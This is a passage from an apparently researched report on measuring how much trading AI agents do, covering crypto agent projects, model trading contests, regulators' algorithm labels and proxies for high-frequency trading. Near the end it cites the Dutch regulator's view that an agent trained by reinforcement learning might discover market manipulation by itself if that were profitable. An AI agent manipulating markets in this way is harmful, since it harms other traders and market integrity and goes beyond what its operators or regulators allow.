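To measure profits, Yu and colleagues used a different sample of 11 projects on the Solana blockchain. At the end of February 2026, the 11 treasuries together were $34.3 million ahead, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' own tokens were $191.7 million behind. Each treasury holds a basket of other tokens, and buyers of the project's own token have no reliable claim on its earnings.

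The holders' net loss, the difference between gains of about $2.2 billion and losses of about $2.4 billion, was unevenly spread. Multiplying each project's average result by its number of wallets attributes about $166 million of it to one project, Aiccelerate DAO, which had only 1% of the wallets. The median wallet lost less than $30 at every project and roughly nothing at some. The top 1% of winning wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. The paper gives two figures for the holders' peak combined profit, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion, so the height of the boom is uncertain.

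It is also unclear how much of the treasuries' $34.3 million came from trading. Yu and colleagues inferred trades from daily balances, treating every increase as a purchase at that day's price and every decrease as a sale. If a project moved tokens to another of its own wallets after the price had doubled, the method would record a profit without any sale. Eliza's treasury had shrunk from a peak of $23 million to $138,957 by November 2025, so most of its recorded gains probably came from such transfers or from real sales. The public balances do not distinguish the two, and a person rather than the agent may have decided to make the real sales.

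The study gives a reasonable picture of projects that advertise AI trading but little evidence about AI trading itself. The projects that seemed most visible often earned their money by selling a token, which requires publicity.

### Contests between language models

Public contests solve one of these problems, because the organisers know that a model chose the trades. In one, Alpha Arena, language models trade real money on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Yu and colleagues also summarise several tests that use recorded or live market data. In *StockBench*, most agents built on language models failed to beat buying and holding large US shares over four months. Results from *AI-Trader*, which covered US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, suggest that a more capable model is not necessarily a better trader. In *When Agents Trade*, the design of the system around the model, including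 its tools and memory, affected profits more than the choice of model.

Contests have an advantage over lists of advertised projects because the organisers choose the entrants before anyone knows the results and report the losers as well as the winners. But the organisers enter general-purpose models with the same public information, whereas a trading firm might give its agent data that nobody else has. An operator with a profitable agent would also have little reason to enter it in a contest where rivals can watch each trade. All three tests date from 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so the results are a poor guide to what a well-equipped agent can earn now.

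### How visibility distorts the count

Selection bias occurs when the chance of appearing in a sample depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose 100 AI agents trade in a market and 20 are profitable. Most operators of profitable agents hide them, so only 10% of those agents are visible, compared with 80% of the others. An observer sees two profitable agents and 64 unprofitable ones, and concludes that about 3% of agents make money, when the true figure is 20%.

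The bias also affects volume and profit. Suppose each profitable agent trades $10 million a year and earns $100,000, while each unprofitable agent trades $1 million and loses $10,000.

| | All 100 agents | The 66 visible agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are profitable | 20% | 3% |
| Volume | $280 million | $84 million |
| Combined profit | +$1.2 million | −$440,000 |

The observer has found two-thirds of the agents but only 30% of their volume, and thinks that agents lose money as a group when they actually make money. A larger sample of visible agents would not correct this, because the hidden agents trade more and earn more on average than the visible ones.

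The observer can easily correct the count if they know how much less visible the profitable agents are. In the example they are one-eighth as visible as the others, so the two observed profitable agents represent 16. With the 64 others, that makes 16 out of 80, or 20%. If the profitable agents were half as visible, the true share would be 6%, and if they were one-fiftieth as visible, it would be 61%. The observed 3% is compatible with all of these, so the observer can't work out the right multiplier from the visible agents alone.

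Among the ten crypto projects, visibility depended on where the money came from. The four that raised money by launching tokens had public wallets, or at least dashboards and posts about their trades. The four that worked through their users' own wallets had no public treasury to inspect. An operator that trades only its own money and sells no token would not have been among the 1,900 projects, although its wallet might still appear, unnamed, on a public ledger.

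Hedge funds provide better evidence, because researchers can compare what funds disclose with what they earn. *Unobserved Performance of Hedge Funds* (Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert, 2024) measures the gap between the returns each fund firm reported and the returns on the shares disclosed in its quarterly filings, after adjusting for risk. If a firm reports a 5% gain and its disclosed shares gained 2%, the other three points came from something the filings do not show, such as trades between reporting dates, derivatives or bets on falling prices. Firms with a large gap went on to outperform firms with a small one by 6.36% a year. This outperformance did not appear in the disclosed portfolios, so someone who judged the funds by their filings alone would have missed much of their skill.

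This comparison works only because the funds reported their total returns. Someone who trades privately with an AI agent reports neither holdings nor returns, so the same comparison can't be made. The study's returns also came from firms that chose to report them to databases, and very private firms may differ from those in either direction.

### Silence is not skill

Secrecy can also hide that a trader has no edge. A manager who charges high fees for a portfolio that closely follows the market index has good reason to keep it private, because clients who saw it would leave. Kang and colleagues found that investors chose better among hedge funds that disclosed their holdings, which suggests that weak managers benefit when clients cannot look. In crypto, a project that advertises an autonomous trader without revealing its setup can hide that the trading add-on is missing or that an employee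 makes the trades.

If unprofitable operators were as likely to hide as profitable ones, the visible agents would be a fair sample. With 10% of each group visible in the example above, the observer would find two profitable agents and eight others, and correctly conclude that 20% make money. The bias can also reverse, because people who choose when to publish tend to do so after making money. If 80% of the profitable agents and 10% of the others were visible, the observer would find 16 profitable agents and eight others, and conclude that two-thirds of agents are profitable.

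The bias in a list of declared agents probably depends on whether operators earn their money from trading profits or from fees and token sales, since those who need clients or buyers have the most reason to hide an agent that fails. Such a list mixes the two kinds of operator, and a researcher should at least separate them before drawing conclusions about agents that are not on it.

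## Labels and reporting rules

A regulator can make reporting a condition of access to a market, so it does not have to rely on voluntary surveys. It can also require labels in the trading records that identify who or what sent an order. These labels, which most of the public never sees, can apply to a firm, an account, an algorithm or a single order, and the level determines which totals the regulator can calculate.

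### Labels on firms and accounts

The coarsest label covers a whole firm. Investment firms in the EU must notify their national regulator if they trade by algorithm. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, cut this duty back in 2026, and firms now have to notify it only when they start or stop algorithmic trading on a Dutch venue (*Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified*, 2026). ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms an exception, so the resulting list must be close to a list of professional traders.

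China labels accounts that trade by computer program. Since October 2024, China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) rules have required investors to file a report before they trade shares this way. The report covers the size and source of the account's money, its type of strategy, its software and the highest rate at which it will send orders. An account that sends or cancels at least 300 orders in a second, or 20,000 in a day, counts as high-frequency and faces closer supervision.

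Chinese exchanges had begun to collect such reports a year earlier, so the CSRC could already count the fastest accounts. In July 2024 it counted just over 1,600, more than 20% fewer than at the start of the year. Some operators may have left the market, and others may have slowed their programs to stay below the threshold. An AI agent built on a language model might take several seconds to decide on each trade, so it would probably never count as high-frequency.

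The US Consolidated Audit Trail is a much larger record. Exchanges and brokers report every order in US-listed shares and options to it, from arrival to execution or cancellation. An anonymised identifier links each order to a customer. If SEC staff knew which customers used AI agents, they could add up those customers' orders, volume and trading profits, three of the four parts of the footprint. But the record doesn't show whether a learned model chose the trades.

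The SEC reduced the audit trail in 2026 and may change it further. On 13 January it approved an amendment that ended the reporting of customers' names, addresses and tax numbers but kept the anonymised identifiers, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*. In March it approved cuts that it expects to save $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget (SEC, 2026). In April it opened a review of the whole system with its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) and asked, among other things, whether to replace the audit trail, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. The SEC has since proposed to oversee the system directly, and brokers and exchanges would keep sending their data to one central place, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails*.

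### Labels on algorithms and orders

EU labels identify individual algorithms. When an investment firm trades for itself, or for a client who lets it choose the investments, its transaction report must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the British version of the rule, requires an identifier that is unique to each set of code or trading strategy and used consistently by the firm. A second field in the report identifies the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade. Exchanges keep similar identifiers for all orders, including those that never lead to a trade.

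The EU records can therefore separate choosing a trade from carrying it out. If a fund manager decides to buy a million shares and a program splits up the purchase, the field for the decision identifies a person and the field for execution identifies an algorithm.

The EU has so far kept the identifiers despite its efforts to simplify reporting. ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025) left the existing rules for transaction reports and order records in place. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) listed fields that national regulators should no longer prioritise, such as option type, but the algorithm field was not among them. In the longer term, ESMA wants a single framework in which firms report each transaction once, but it has not decided which data the new reports will contain.

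Britain will also let exchanges use a new code, NPEX, which shows that a human made a decision but doesn't identify the person, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026). Regulators will therefore still be able to tell whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

Counting the identifiers would be a poor way to count algorithms. ESMA warns that some firms might treat trading in many shares on many exchanges as one strategy, while others claim to have thousands. It is also unclear when a change creates a new algorithm, so a firm whose language model rewrites its trading rules every night could have one identifier a year or 250. Adding up the money traded avoids these problems because the total is the same however a firm divides its trading.

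India extends algorithm labels to individual investors. Under a February 2025 circular from its securities regulator, SEBI, exchanges assign identifiers to the algorithms that retail investors use, and orders from those algorithms carry them. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them if they send more than ten orders a second, a threshold the exchanges set. After several delays, SEBI set 1 April 2026 as the date by which the rules would apply to all brokers.

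SEBI also distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see and reproduce, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic they cannot. The black box category is the closest any of these regimes comes to a label for AI, since it would include most neural networks, but it would also include a simple fixed rule that its seller keeps secret.

US futures exchanges label each order. CME Group, which runs the largest of them, requires orders to be marked as manual or automated. Under its rules, an order counts as automated even if a person decided on it and an execution program then split it up, so the mark does not show whether a person or a program chose the trade.

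The table compares how several kinds of trader would appear under the European and American labels.

| Trader | EU: who decided | EU: who executed | US futures mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund manager whose purchase a program splits up | Person | Algorithm | Automated |
| Trading firm's program with fixed rules | Algorithm | Algorithm | Automated |
| Trading firm's program with a learned model | Algorithm | Algorithm | Automated |
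| Employee who confirms orders that a model drafts | Probably a person | Depends on the set-up | Probably manual |
| Customer's own agent, trading through a broker | Empty | Depends on the broker | Automated |

Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* notes that EU rules on algorithmic trading do not specifically address AI. A regulator who wants to tell learned models from fixed rules has to ask the firms.

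### Two counts of high-frequency trading

High-frequency trading (HFT) is algorithmic trading that depends on speed, sends many orders and holds positions briefly. Estimates of HFT show how much a result can depend on what is labelled. In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, written for ESMA, Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) measured HFT in two ways using the same data. The data covered 100 shares from nine countries on 12 trading venues in May 2013. They contained 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, such as new orders and cancellations, and included a code for each trader.

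They first identified 20 of 394 groups as HFT firms, using company websites, news articles, industry events and, in some cases, the views of supervisors. They then counted everything those groups traded.

Then they classified behaviour by how long orders lasted before the sender changed or cancelled them. If the fastest 10% of a group's changes and cancellations in a share came within 100 milliseconds, all of the group's trading in that share counted as HFT.

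| HFT's share of | By list of firms | By lifetime of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Investment banks explain most of the gap, accounting for 22 percentage points of the 43%, while the listed HFT firms account for 19 and other firms for 2. Suppose a bank trades €100 million of a share, €20 million through a fast trading desk and €80 million for pension funds, so the correct HFT figure is €20 million. The list of firms counts none of the bank's trading, because its main business is not HFT. The lifetime rule may count all €100 million, because the fast desk sends so many orders that it determines the group's fastest 10%.

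Bouveret and colleagues therefore treat 24% as a likely lower bound and 43% as a likely upper bound. The bounds are not reliable for every exchange. On the Italian exchange, the list of firms gave a higher figure than the lifetime rule, 25% against 20%. On the Spanish exchange, the lifetime rule gave 32% but the list gave zero, because none of the listed firms was a direct member, although some may have traded through other members.

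The upper figure also depends on the choice of 100 milliseconds. HFT's share of value traded falls to 37% with a limit of 50 milliseconds and rises to 60% with a limit of 500. HFT has no natural boundary, so no limit is the correct one. Official definitions also depend on the limits chosen. A German law of 2013 used more than two messages a second, or 75,000 a day, as one of its criteria, while the Chinese rules use 300 a second or 20,000 a day. An account that sends 30,000 messages at a steady pace through the day could meet the Chinese test and fail the German one.

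A list of "AI firms" would probably have the same defects as the list of HFT firms. It would miss a learned model at a large bank and include the fixed-rule programs of a firm known for AI.

### What the futures label yielded

Exchanges mark each order as manual or automated, so staff at the US futures regulator, the CFTC, could identify automated trading without inferring it from speed. Two CFTC researchers, Richard Haynes and John Roberts, compared the two years to October 2014 with the two years to October 2016. Markets Media (2017) reported that automated trading had grown strongly in dairy, grain and livestock futures, where it had been less common. The CFTC (2019) studied 30 contracts from 2013 to 2018 and found that the percentage of orders placed automatically had increased.

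Haynes and Roberts also recorded whether each trade had a program on both sides, one side or neither. This information is needed to convert the share of trades with a program on at least one side into the share of all trade sides taken by programs.

Timothy Massad, then chairman of the CFTC, said in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading* that more than 70% of futures trading had become automated over the previous few years. This figure is a good measure of automation and sets a rough ceiling on the share of futures trading done by AI agents without human approval, but a ceiling above 70% rules out very little.

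### Asking firms what their algorithms learned

To learn what the labels leave out, the AFM sent questionnaires in 2022 to firms that trade with their own money and discussed the answers with the firms' specialists. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* reports that 80–100% of the firms' algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine learning component. The sample consisted of four major firms, according to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*.

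Firms' answers depended on how the question was worded. A firm might say no if asked whether it used machine learning in its trading, but yes if asked whether its algorithms used the output of a learned model to set a price. The AFM gives the example of a program that buys a share if the forecast price one second later is higher than the current price. The forecast could come from a rule supplied by experienced traders, such as "if the price has risen more than 1% in ten seconds, it will keep rising", or from a model trained on past data. The instruction to buy would be the same in both cases, and some firms would say that the trading algorithm itself involved no machine learning.

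The AFM calls the second version "implicitly" based on machine learning and found that it was the usual kind. The models typically used hundreds or thousands of measurements, mostly from the order book, and firms regularly updated the weight of each measurement in the forecast. People still wrote the rules for acting on a forecast. In an "explicit" version, the model itself would choose the action. The main example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. None of the firms used it for trading, but most thought it might become promising.

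A program of the implicit kind still meets the definition of an AI trading agent if its learned forecast determines whether it trades and nobody approves the order. Some options algorithms in the study fit the definition less clearly because they used learning only to estimate quantities such as volatility. The Bank of England's figure of at most 9% of firms may leave out many programs like the Dutch ones.

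The AFM's 80–100% is a share of algorithms, which, like a share of firms, reveals little about trading volume. The AFM could measure that volume with little extra effort. EU transaction reports already identify each algorithm, so a firm would only need to send a list of the ones that rely on learned models, and the regulator could then add up their trades. This would work for trades that a firm makes for itself, which is most of what these firms do, and it would not require a new field in any report.

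The AFM has kept asking about AI since, though in less detail, judging by its published figures. The AFM (2023) reported that algorithms accounted for 74% of transactions on Dutch markets, mostly from non-Dutch firms. In 2024 it began working with Oxford University on trading models and the risk of manipulation, according to Bloomberg's *Dutch Regulator Works to Develop Better Algorithm Controls* (2024). The AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) then surveyed 323 institutions and found that 53% used AI or planned to within a year. The share among proprietary traders was 72%, and their uses included price forecasting and improving trading strategies.

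In April 2026 the AFM made AI a priority for the yearly self-assessments that algorithmic trading firms must carry out, and said it would request reports from some firms in the third quarter. It expects firms to be able to explain their algorithms. The firms in the 2022 study were not very worried about this, since they thought a regulator should judge an algorithm by its orders and not by how it arrived at them. The AFM warned that the study's observations could quickly become inaccurate, and this applies most to the finding about reinforcement learning, which is now four years old.

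### Agents that customers connect to their brokers

In 2026 several US brokers began to let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Public began its rollout on 31 March, Robinhood on 27 May and the crypto exchange Coinbase on 11 June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood uses dedicated accounts for agents and notifies the customer of every trade. It treats the agents as third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them.

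On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about these products and asked for a reply by 31 July. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether existing rules can apply. They also worried that agents trained on similar data might make the same trades at once. Finder's account of the letter mentions no question about how much the agents trade, although the answer would help show whether this herding is a serious risk.

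AI traders using accounts that brokers set up for agents may be the easiest to measure. Robinhood presumably knows which of its accounts have an agent, because it set them up for that purpose. If the SEC requested a list from each broker and matched it with the identifiers in the Consolidated Audit Trail, it could work out how much the accounts traded and made in shares and options. The lists would miss customers whose software logs in as if it were a person, and would include some accounts whose owners approve every trade.

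EU labels would be less useful for this group. The algorithm identifier covers only decisions made within the investment firm, so if a customer's agent picked a share, the broker would report the customer as the buyer and leave the decision field empty. India's rules cover such a customer better because the exchange's identifier is meant to accompany the order from the customer's program.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in an interaction and could link to more information about the agent. They also suggest that businesses that run agents log what the agents do. ERC-8004, a technical standard that Ethereum developers proposed in 2025, includes a public registry where agents can list themselves.

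A public identifier would reduce the profits of a trader with an edge. In Kyle's model, the insider makes nothing once market makers can identify the insider's order. Public registries are therefore likely to attract the agents that benefit from publicity, such as those whose operators sell tokens. The EU's algorithm identifiers suit financial markets better because they go to exchanges and regulators but not to other traders.

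### Would confidential reporting cost traders much?

In principle, disclosing an AI agent to a regulator should do a trader little harm, since traders hide mainly from rivals and a regulator can keep the disclosure confidential.

The cost of reporting depends on what might leak and how likely a leak is. In the earlier example based on Kyle's model, an insider makes $5,000 alone but only $2,357 if one rival has the same information. If a report to the regulator has a 2% chance of reaching one rival in time, the insider loses $53 on average, or about 1% of the profit. With a 30% chance, the average loss is $793, or 16%. The argument is therefore stronger for traders who trust the regulator.

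Some distrust is reasonable. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, and traders used unpublished earnings announcements from it to make more than $4 million. A database of every order and customer is a more tempting target. Brokers have long complained about the privacy and data risks of the Consolidated Audit Trail, according to *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by their US trade association, SIFMA. The SEC has removed names and addresses, which limits the harm to customers from a leak but does less to protect trading strategies, which someone might reconstruct from the orders.

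The content of the report matters as well. In the United States, the CFTC proposed rules for automated trading in 2015 that would have required firms to keep their source code available for government inspection. After strong objections, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) proposed extra steps before CFTC staff could see the code. The CFTC withdrew the whole plan in 2020. A firm's source code can contain its entire trading advantage, so even a small chance of a leak could be very costly.

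Regulators in the EU and the US already receive the trades, so to measure the footprint they only need to know whether a learned model chooses the trades for each algorithm or account. A rival who found this out could not copy the strategy. A manipulator might still find it useful, because the AFM found that models that rely heavily on the order book may be easier to mislead with fake orders. But disclosing this adds little risk compared with the trading records firms already hand over.

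This is also a convenient time to ask for it. ESMA has yet to design its new reports, and the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) scheduled a consultation on the technical format of British reports for October 2026. It would be difficult to write a question that has one clear answer for each algorithm, since firms could answer the AFM's question either yes or no. "Does the output of a model trained on data determine whether, when or at what price this algorithm trades?" would be better than "Does this algorithm use AI?"

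An operator whose strategy is illegal could label its agent as a fixed-rule program. A mandatory label would still have some value, since a false label would be an offence in itself and might be easier to prove than intent to manipulate prices. Regulators could also check a random sample of labels. Some manipulators may label their agents honestly because they don't know they are manipulating the market. The AFM thinks it likely that an agent trained by reinforcement learning would discover manipulation by itself if it were profitable.

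An operator's poor understanding of its agent is a smaller problem for measurement than it seems, because the operator can still report that the agent is a learned model and how much it traded. Strategy is harder to report. The Chinese report includes a strategy type, but an agent that starts as a market maker could drift into betting on price trends without anyone updating the form. ESMA points out that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms may also buy software without realising that it contains an algorithm, and would then give a wrong answer in good faith.

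Offshore operators are the hardest to reach. If a foreign fund trades through a European broker, the broker must identify it by a code for legal entities, under the rule reproduced in ESMA's *Article 26*. The regulator can then see how much the fund trades, but the algorithm identifier does not cover programs inside the fund. However, when a client outside the EU's rules sends orders through a broker's direct connection to an exchange, ESMA holds the broker responsible for the client's compliance. A regulator could require the broker to ask whether the client uses an AI agent, although the client might lie or switch to a broker that doesn't ask.

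When a crypto wallet trades directly on a blockchain, there is no broker, and nobody has to report its orders or identify its owner. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI agent controls the wallet starts with the same public ledger as everyone else.

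## Inferring hidden traders from public market data

Outside researchers rarely see regulators' labels, but they can see a stock exchange's trades and quotes, often timed to the millisecond. For about fifteen years they have used these data to estimate HFT with proxies, which are quantities that tend to rise with an activity they cannot observe directly. Bouveret and colleagues used order lifetimes in a similar way to reach their 43% estimate. HFT is a good test of whether the same approach could find AI agents, because a few exchanges have labelled it and researchers can check their estimates against the labels.

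### Four common traces

One popular proxy for high-frequency trading (HFT) is the number of messages per trade, counting every new order, change and cancellation. It should rise with HFT because fast market makers keep replacing their quotes. But it also rises when a pension fund's execution program keeps adjusting the pieces of a large order, when someone floods an exchange with orders to slow down rivals, or when few people trade. It can even fall as HFT increases, because fast market makers' own trades add to the trade count.

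The ratio of quoted to traded shares is similar. A program that offers 500 shares at 20 prices in turn has quoted 10,000 shares, even if it sells only 100. A slow trader who makes one very large offer raises the ratio too.

Odd lots, traditionally trades of fewer than 100 shares, are a sign of programs that split orders into small pieces, but also of high share prices, since $10,000 buys 1,000 shares at $10 but only ten at $1,000. Odd lots now account for 70% of the market, up from 20% in 2005, according to the trading software company FlexTrade, and purchases by small investors explain part of the growth. The definition also changed on 3 November 2025, when the standard lot for US shares priced between $250 and $1,000 became 40 shares, according to Cboe's *The Impact Round Lot Reform Had on U.S. Equities Market Quality*. A trade of 50 shares at $500 was an odd lot in October 2025 but not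 in December, so a researcher who relied on the official definition would see a drop in odd lots unrelated to high-frequency trading.

Rapid quote changes should become more common as HFT increases, because fast market makers undercut each other by a cent and withdraw their offers when prices move. Quotes also change quickly when there is news.

An exchange's rules affect which traces HFT leaves. In India, changing an order uses one message from a trader's paid allowance, while cancelling and resubmitting it uses two. In 2015, traders in large Indian shares changed orders 17 times as often as they cancelled them, so counting cancellations would have missed most of the activity. In China, investors generally can't resell shares on the day they buy them, which makes market making unattractive, and fast traders mostly accept other people's offers instead.

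Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality*, designed a proxy for high-frequency trading (HFT) based on the delay in the prices that small investors see. In China, those prices are typically three to six seconds old, while the best quotes on the Shenzhen exchange change one to seven times a second early in the day. A trader who repeatedly sends orders at exactly the best available price therefore probably has faster data. Among the largest companies, such orders arrived a median of 0.02 seconds after the latest change in the best quotes, compared with 0.06 seconds for other orders. They made up about 30% of the orders studied, but Guo and colleagues warn that this is not HFT's share of the market. A trader with delayed prices can also match the best price if it has not changed.

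*Identifying High Frequency Trading activity without proprietary data* (Chakrabarty, Comerton-Forde and Pascual, 2022) tested nine proxies for high-frequency trading (HFT) using labelled records of 50 large Indian shares. The labels showed whether an algorithm sent each message and whether that algorithm was trading for its own firm, in which case the paper counted it as HFT. In an average minute, HFT algorithms sent 654 messages per share, algorithms working for clients sent 204 and all other traders sent 56. The correlation between each proxy calculated from all messages and the same proxy calculated from HFT messages alone ranged from 0.68 to 0.98.

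Some of that agreement is automatic, because HFT sent about 72% of the messages, so a count of all messages mostly counts HFT messages. The proxy that best separated HFT from other algorithms counted "strategic runs", chains of at least ten linked, very fast changes to what looks like one order. But HFT took part in only 23% of trades, so a proxy that closely tracks its messages may not track its share of volume.

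### Fitting a model to labelled trades

Researchers can use labelled data to find which combination of public quantities best predicts HFT's share, rather than choosing one proxy. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2009 Nasdaq records of 120 stocks. The records show whether each side of a trade was an HFT firm and which side took liquidity by sending the incoming order. The other side supplied liquidity with an order already in the book.

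On average, HFT firms took liquidity in 33.1% of a stock's daily volume and supplied it in 25.0%. Their overall share depends on how it is counted. Suppose 1,000 shares trade in a day, and HFT firms are on both sides for 100 of them, only take liquidity for 230, only supply it for 150 and are absent from the other 520. They take 33% and supply 25%, close to the real averages. Their share is 29% counting each side separately, and 48% counting all volume with an HFT firm on at least one side.

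The model predicts the two shares for each stock on each day from 24 public quantities, including the price, the number of trades, the spread, volatility and the depth of the book, which is the amount on offer at the best prices. It uses decision trees. One tree might first separate out the stock-days with more than 20,000 trades, then split those by whether depth was above some level. After several such splits, each stock-day is in a small group, and the tree's prediction is the average labelled HFT share in that group. Ibikunle and colleagues average the predictions of many trees built with some randomness, so that their errors partly cancel.

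On stock-days left out of the fitting, the model explained about 82% of the variation in HFT's share. Its typical error was still about 7 percentage points, because the shares vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. The test was also lenient, because the days left out came from the same 120 stocks, and it is easy to guess a stock's share on Tuesday when its Monday and Wednesday shares are in the training data.

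A stricter test used January to June 2009 for fitting and July to December for prediction. The table shows how much of the variation in HFT's share the model and the older proxies each explained. The "across stocks" columns allow for market-wide daily changes, so they mostly reflect differences between stocks. The "within a stock" columns also remove each stock's average.

| Measure | HFT supplying, across stocks | HFT taking, across stocks | HFT supplying, within a stock | HFT taking, within a stock |
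|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 74% | 50% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Number of messages | 53% | 24% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Number of quote changes | 51% | 23% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Quoted to traded shares | 15% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Flickering of prices within 100 milliseconds | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Odd-lot volume | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model beat every older proxy in every column. It is good at ranking stocks by how much HFT they attract, as are counts of messages and quote changes, to a lesser degree. None of the measures is good at detecting whether HFT's share of a given stock rose or fell. The model does capture changes over time that the proxies miss, as Ibikunle and colleagues emphasise, but it explains at most 3% of those changes.

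The amount of HFT is much easier to track than its share of trading. In Ibikunle and colleagues' predictions of HFT volume, the number of messages explained 27% of the variation within a stock for supplying liquidity and 33% for taking it, while a model fitted to volume explained 68% and 64%. Everybody, including HFT firms, trades more on busy days. This probably also helps explain why the proxies did so well in India, where Chakrabarty and colleagues compared counts with counts.

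Ibikunle and colleagues then applied the model to 8,314 US stocks from January 2010 to October 2023. The estimated HFT share averages 31.6% for taking liquidity and 20.8% for supplying it. These estimates rely on patterns from 120 stocks in 2009 holding for thousands of others over the next 14 years. Each tree in the model predicts an average of HFT shares from the 2009 data, so no estimate can exceed the highest share in that data, even if HFT firms later took 90% of the volume in some stock.

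The most useful inputs were trading volume, depth and the value of intermarket sweep orders, a US order type for buying or selling on several exchanges at once. The model's estimate of how much liquidity HFT firms supply rises with depth, and its estimate of how much they take rises with sweep orders. Adding data on messages and split-second quote changes raised the share of variation explained only from 82% to 84%. The model therefore relies largely on the conditions in which HFT firms like to trade, and hardly at all on their distinctive fast quoting.

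### Checks in later years and in Paris

The data on US stocks after 2009 have no HFT labels, so Ibikunle and colleagues checked their estimates against events that should have changed HFT in a known direction. In October 2011, Nasdaq cut the delay in one of its data feeds from three milliseconds to one. Compared with stocks on other exchanges, the estimates for Nasdaq stocks rose by 0.7% of their previous level for HFT that takes liquidity and 1.1% for HFT that supplies it. On 24 July 2017, NYSE Amex introduced a "speed bump", a round-trip delay of 700 microseconds on messages. The estimates for its stocks fell by 2.8% and 4.6% respectively.

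All four changes were in the expected direction, and the larger ones followed the speed bump, which slowed traders directly. The 2011 upgrade mattered less to HFT firms that needed speed, because they could still get faster Nasdaq feeds. But nobody knows how much HFT actually changed in either case, so the checks can't show whether the estimated sizes are right. The direction isn't certain proof either, because if the speed bump made other traders offer fewer shares, depth would fall and the model would estimate less HFT supply even if HFT firms had done nothing different.

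Data from Euronext Paris allow a direct check because a French regulator's HFT labels are available up to 2017. Ibikunle and colleagues fitted a new model to 2009 data from Paris and compared its predictions with the labels for 2010 and 2017. The model did as well in 2017 as in 2010, but in both years it explained very little of the changes within a stock. For HFT that supplies liquidity, it explained 0.07% in 2010 and 0.12% in 2017. For HFT that takes liquidity, it explained 0.30% and 0.34%.

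Volume and depth were the most useful inputs in both places, but the model tested in Paris was trained on Paris data. The test therefore does not show that a model trained in one country works in another. The French labels are also based on how many orders a firm cancels and how quickly, so they could miss a firm that traded on the same signals but cancelled less.

### Spreads and research before earnings news

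HFT's share matters mainly because of its effects, and the estimates let researchers study these over 14 years. Ibikunle and colleagues found that spreads were 38% wider when HFT liquidity taking was one standard deviation higher, and 28% narrower when HFT liquidity supplying was one standard deviation higher. This makes economic sense because fast traders who pick off outdated quotes impose losses on market makers, and fast market makers can update their quotes before this happens.

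The other main result is about how much investors learn before a company reports its earnings. If a share price rises by 10% from 21 trading days before the announcement to one day after it, and 8 points of that rise come in the last three days, investors had learned little in advance. The fraction of the price change that came in those three days was 18% larger with one standard deviation more taking, and 9% smaller with one standard deviation more supplying. Wide spreads make it more expensive to trade on research, so investors have less reason to do the research.

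A 2018 study by Brian Weller linked algorithmic trading to less research before earnings news. Ibikunle and colleagues found that Weller's proxies for algorithmic trading, which include odd lots and cancellations per trade, rise when high-frequency traders take liquidity and fall when they supply it. Someone who relied on these proxies would conclude that fast trading in general discourages research, when the result may apply only to liquidity taking.

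Ibikunle and colleagues do not treat any of these figures as sharp causal effects. HFT firms choose which stocks to trade, and a wide spread may attract them or keep them away, so Ibikunle and colleagues use only the differences in HFT that a stock's earlier price predicts. US share prices normally move in steps of a cent, which is 0.2% of a $5 share but 0.01% of a $100 share. Quotes on expensive shares become outdated after tiny changes in value, which attracts firms that take liquidity, while the relatively large step on cheap shares keeps market making profitable, which attracts firms that supply it.

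This works only if the share price affects spreads solely through HFT, after controlling for size, volatility and a few other factors. Nobody can test that directly, and it seems doubtful because the one-cent minimum price increment limits how narrow the spread on a low-priced share can be, whoever trades it.

The opposite signs are also weaker evidence than they appear. The method divides the link between share price and spread by the link between share price and HFT. In the paper's units, the first link is about 0.20 for both kinds of HFT, and the second is 0.205 for taking and −0.358 for supplying, which gives estimates of 0.97 and −0.56. Because a higher share price goes with more taking and less supplying, the two estimates must have opposite signs, whatever HFT does to spreads. The same applies to the earnings result and to the finding that the signs stayed the same in every year.

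Ibikunle and colleagues also analyzed both kinds of HFT together, using additional statistical assumptions. The two estimates still had opposite signs, but the one for liquidity-supplying HFT shrank from −0.56 to −0.15. The evidence that aggressive fast trading goes with wider spreads therefore looks stronger than the evidence that fast market making goes with much narrower ones.

### Would it work for AI agents?

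To use this method on AI agents, a researcher needs a sample of trades with the agents labelled, a link between label and behaviour that holds outside the sample, and operators who don't change their trading to avoid detection.

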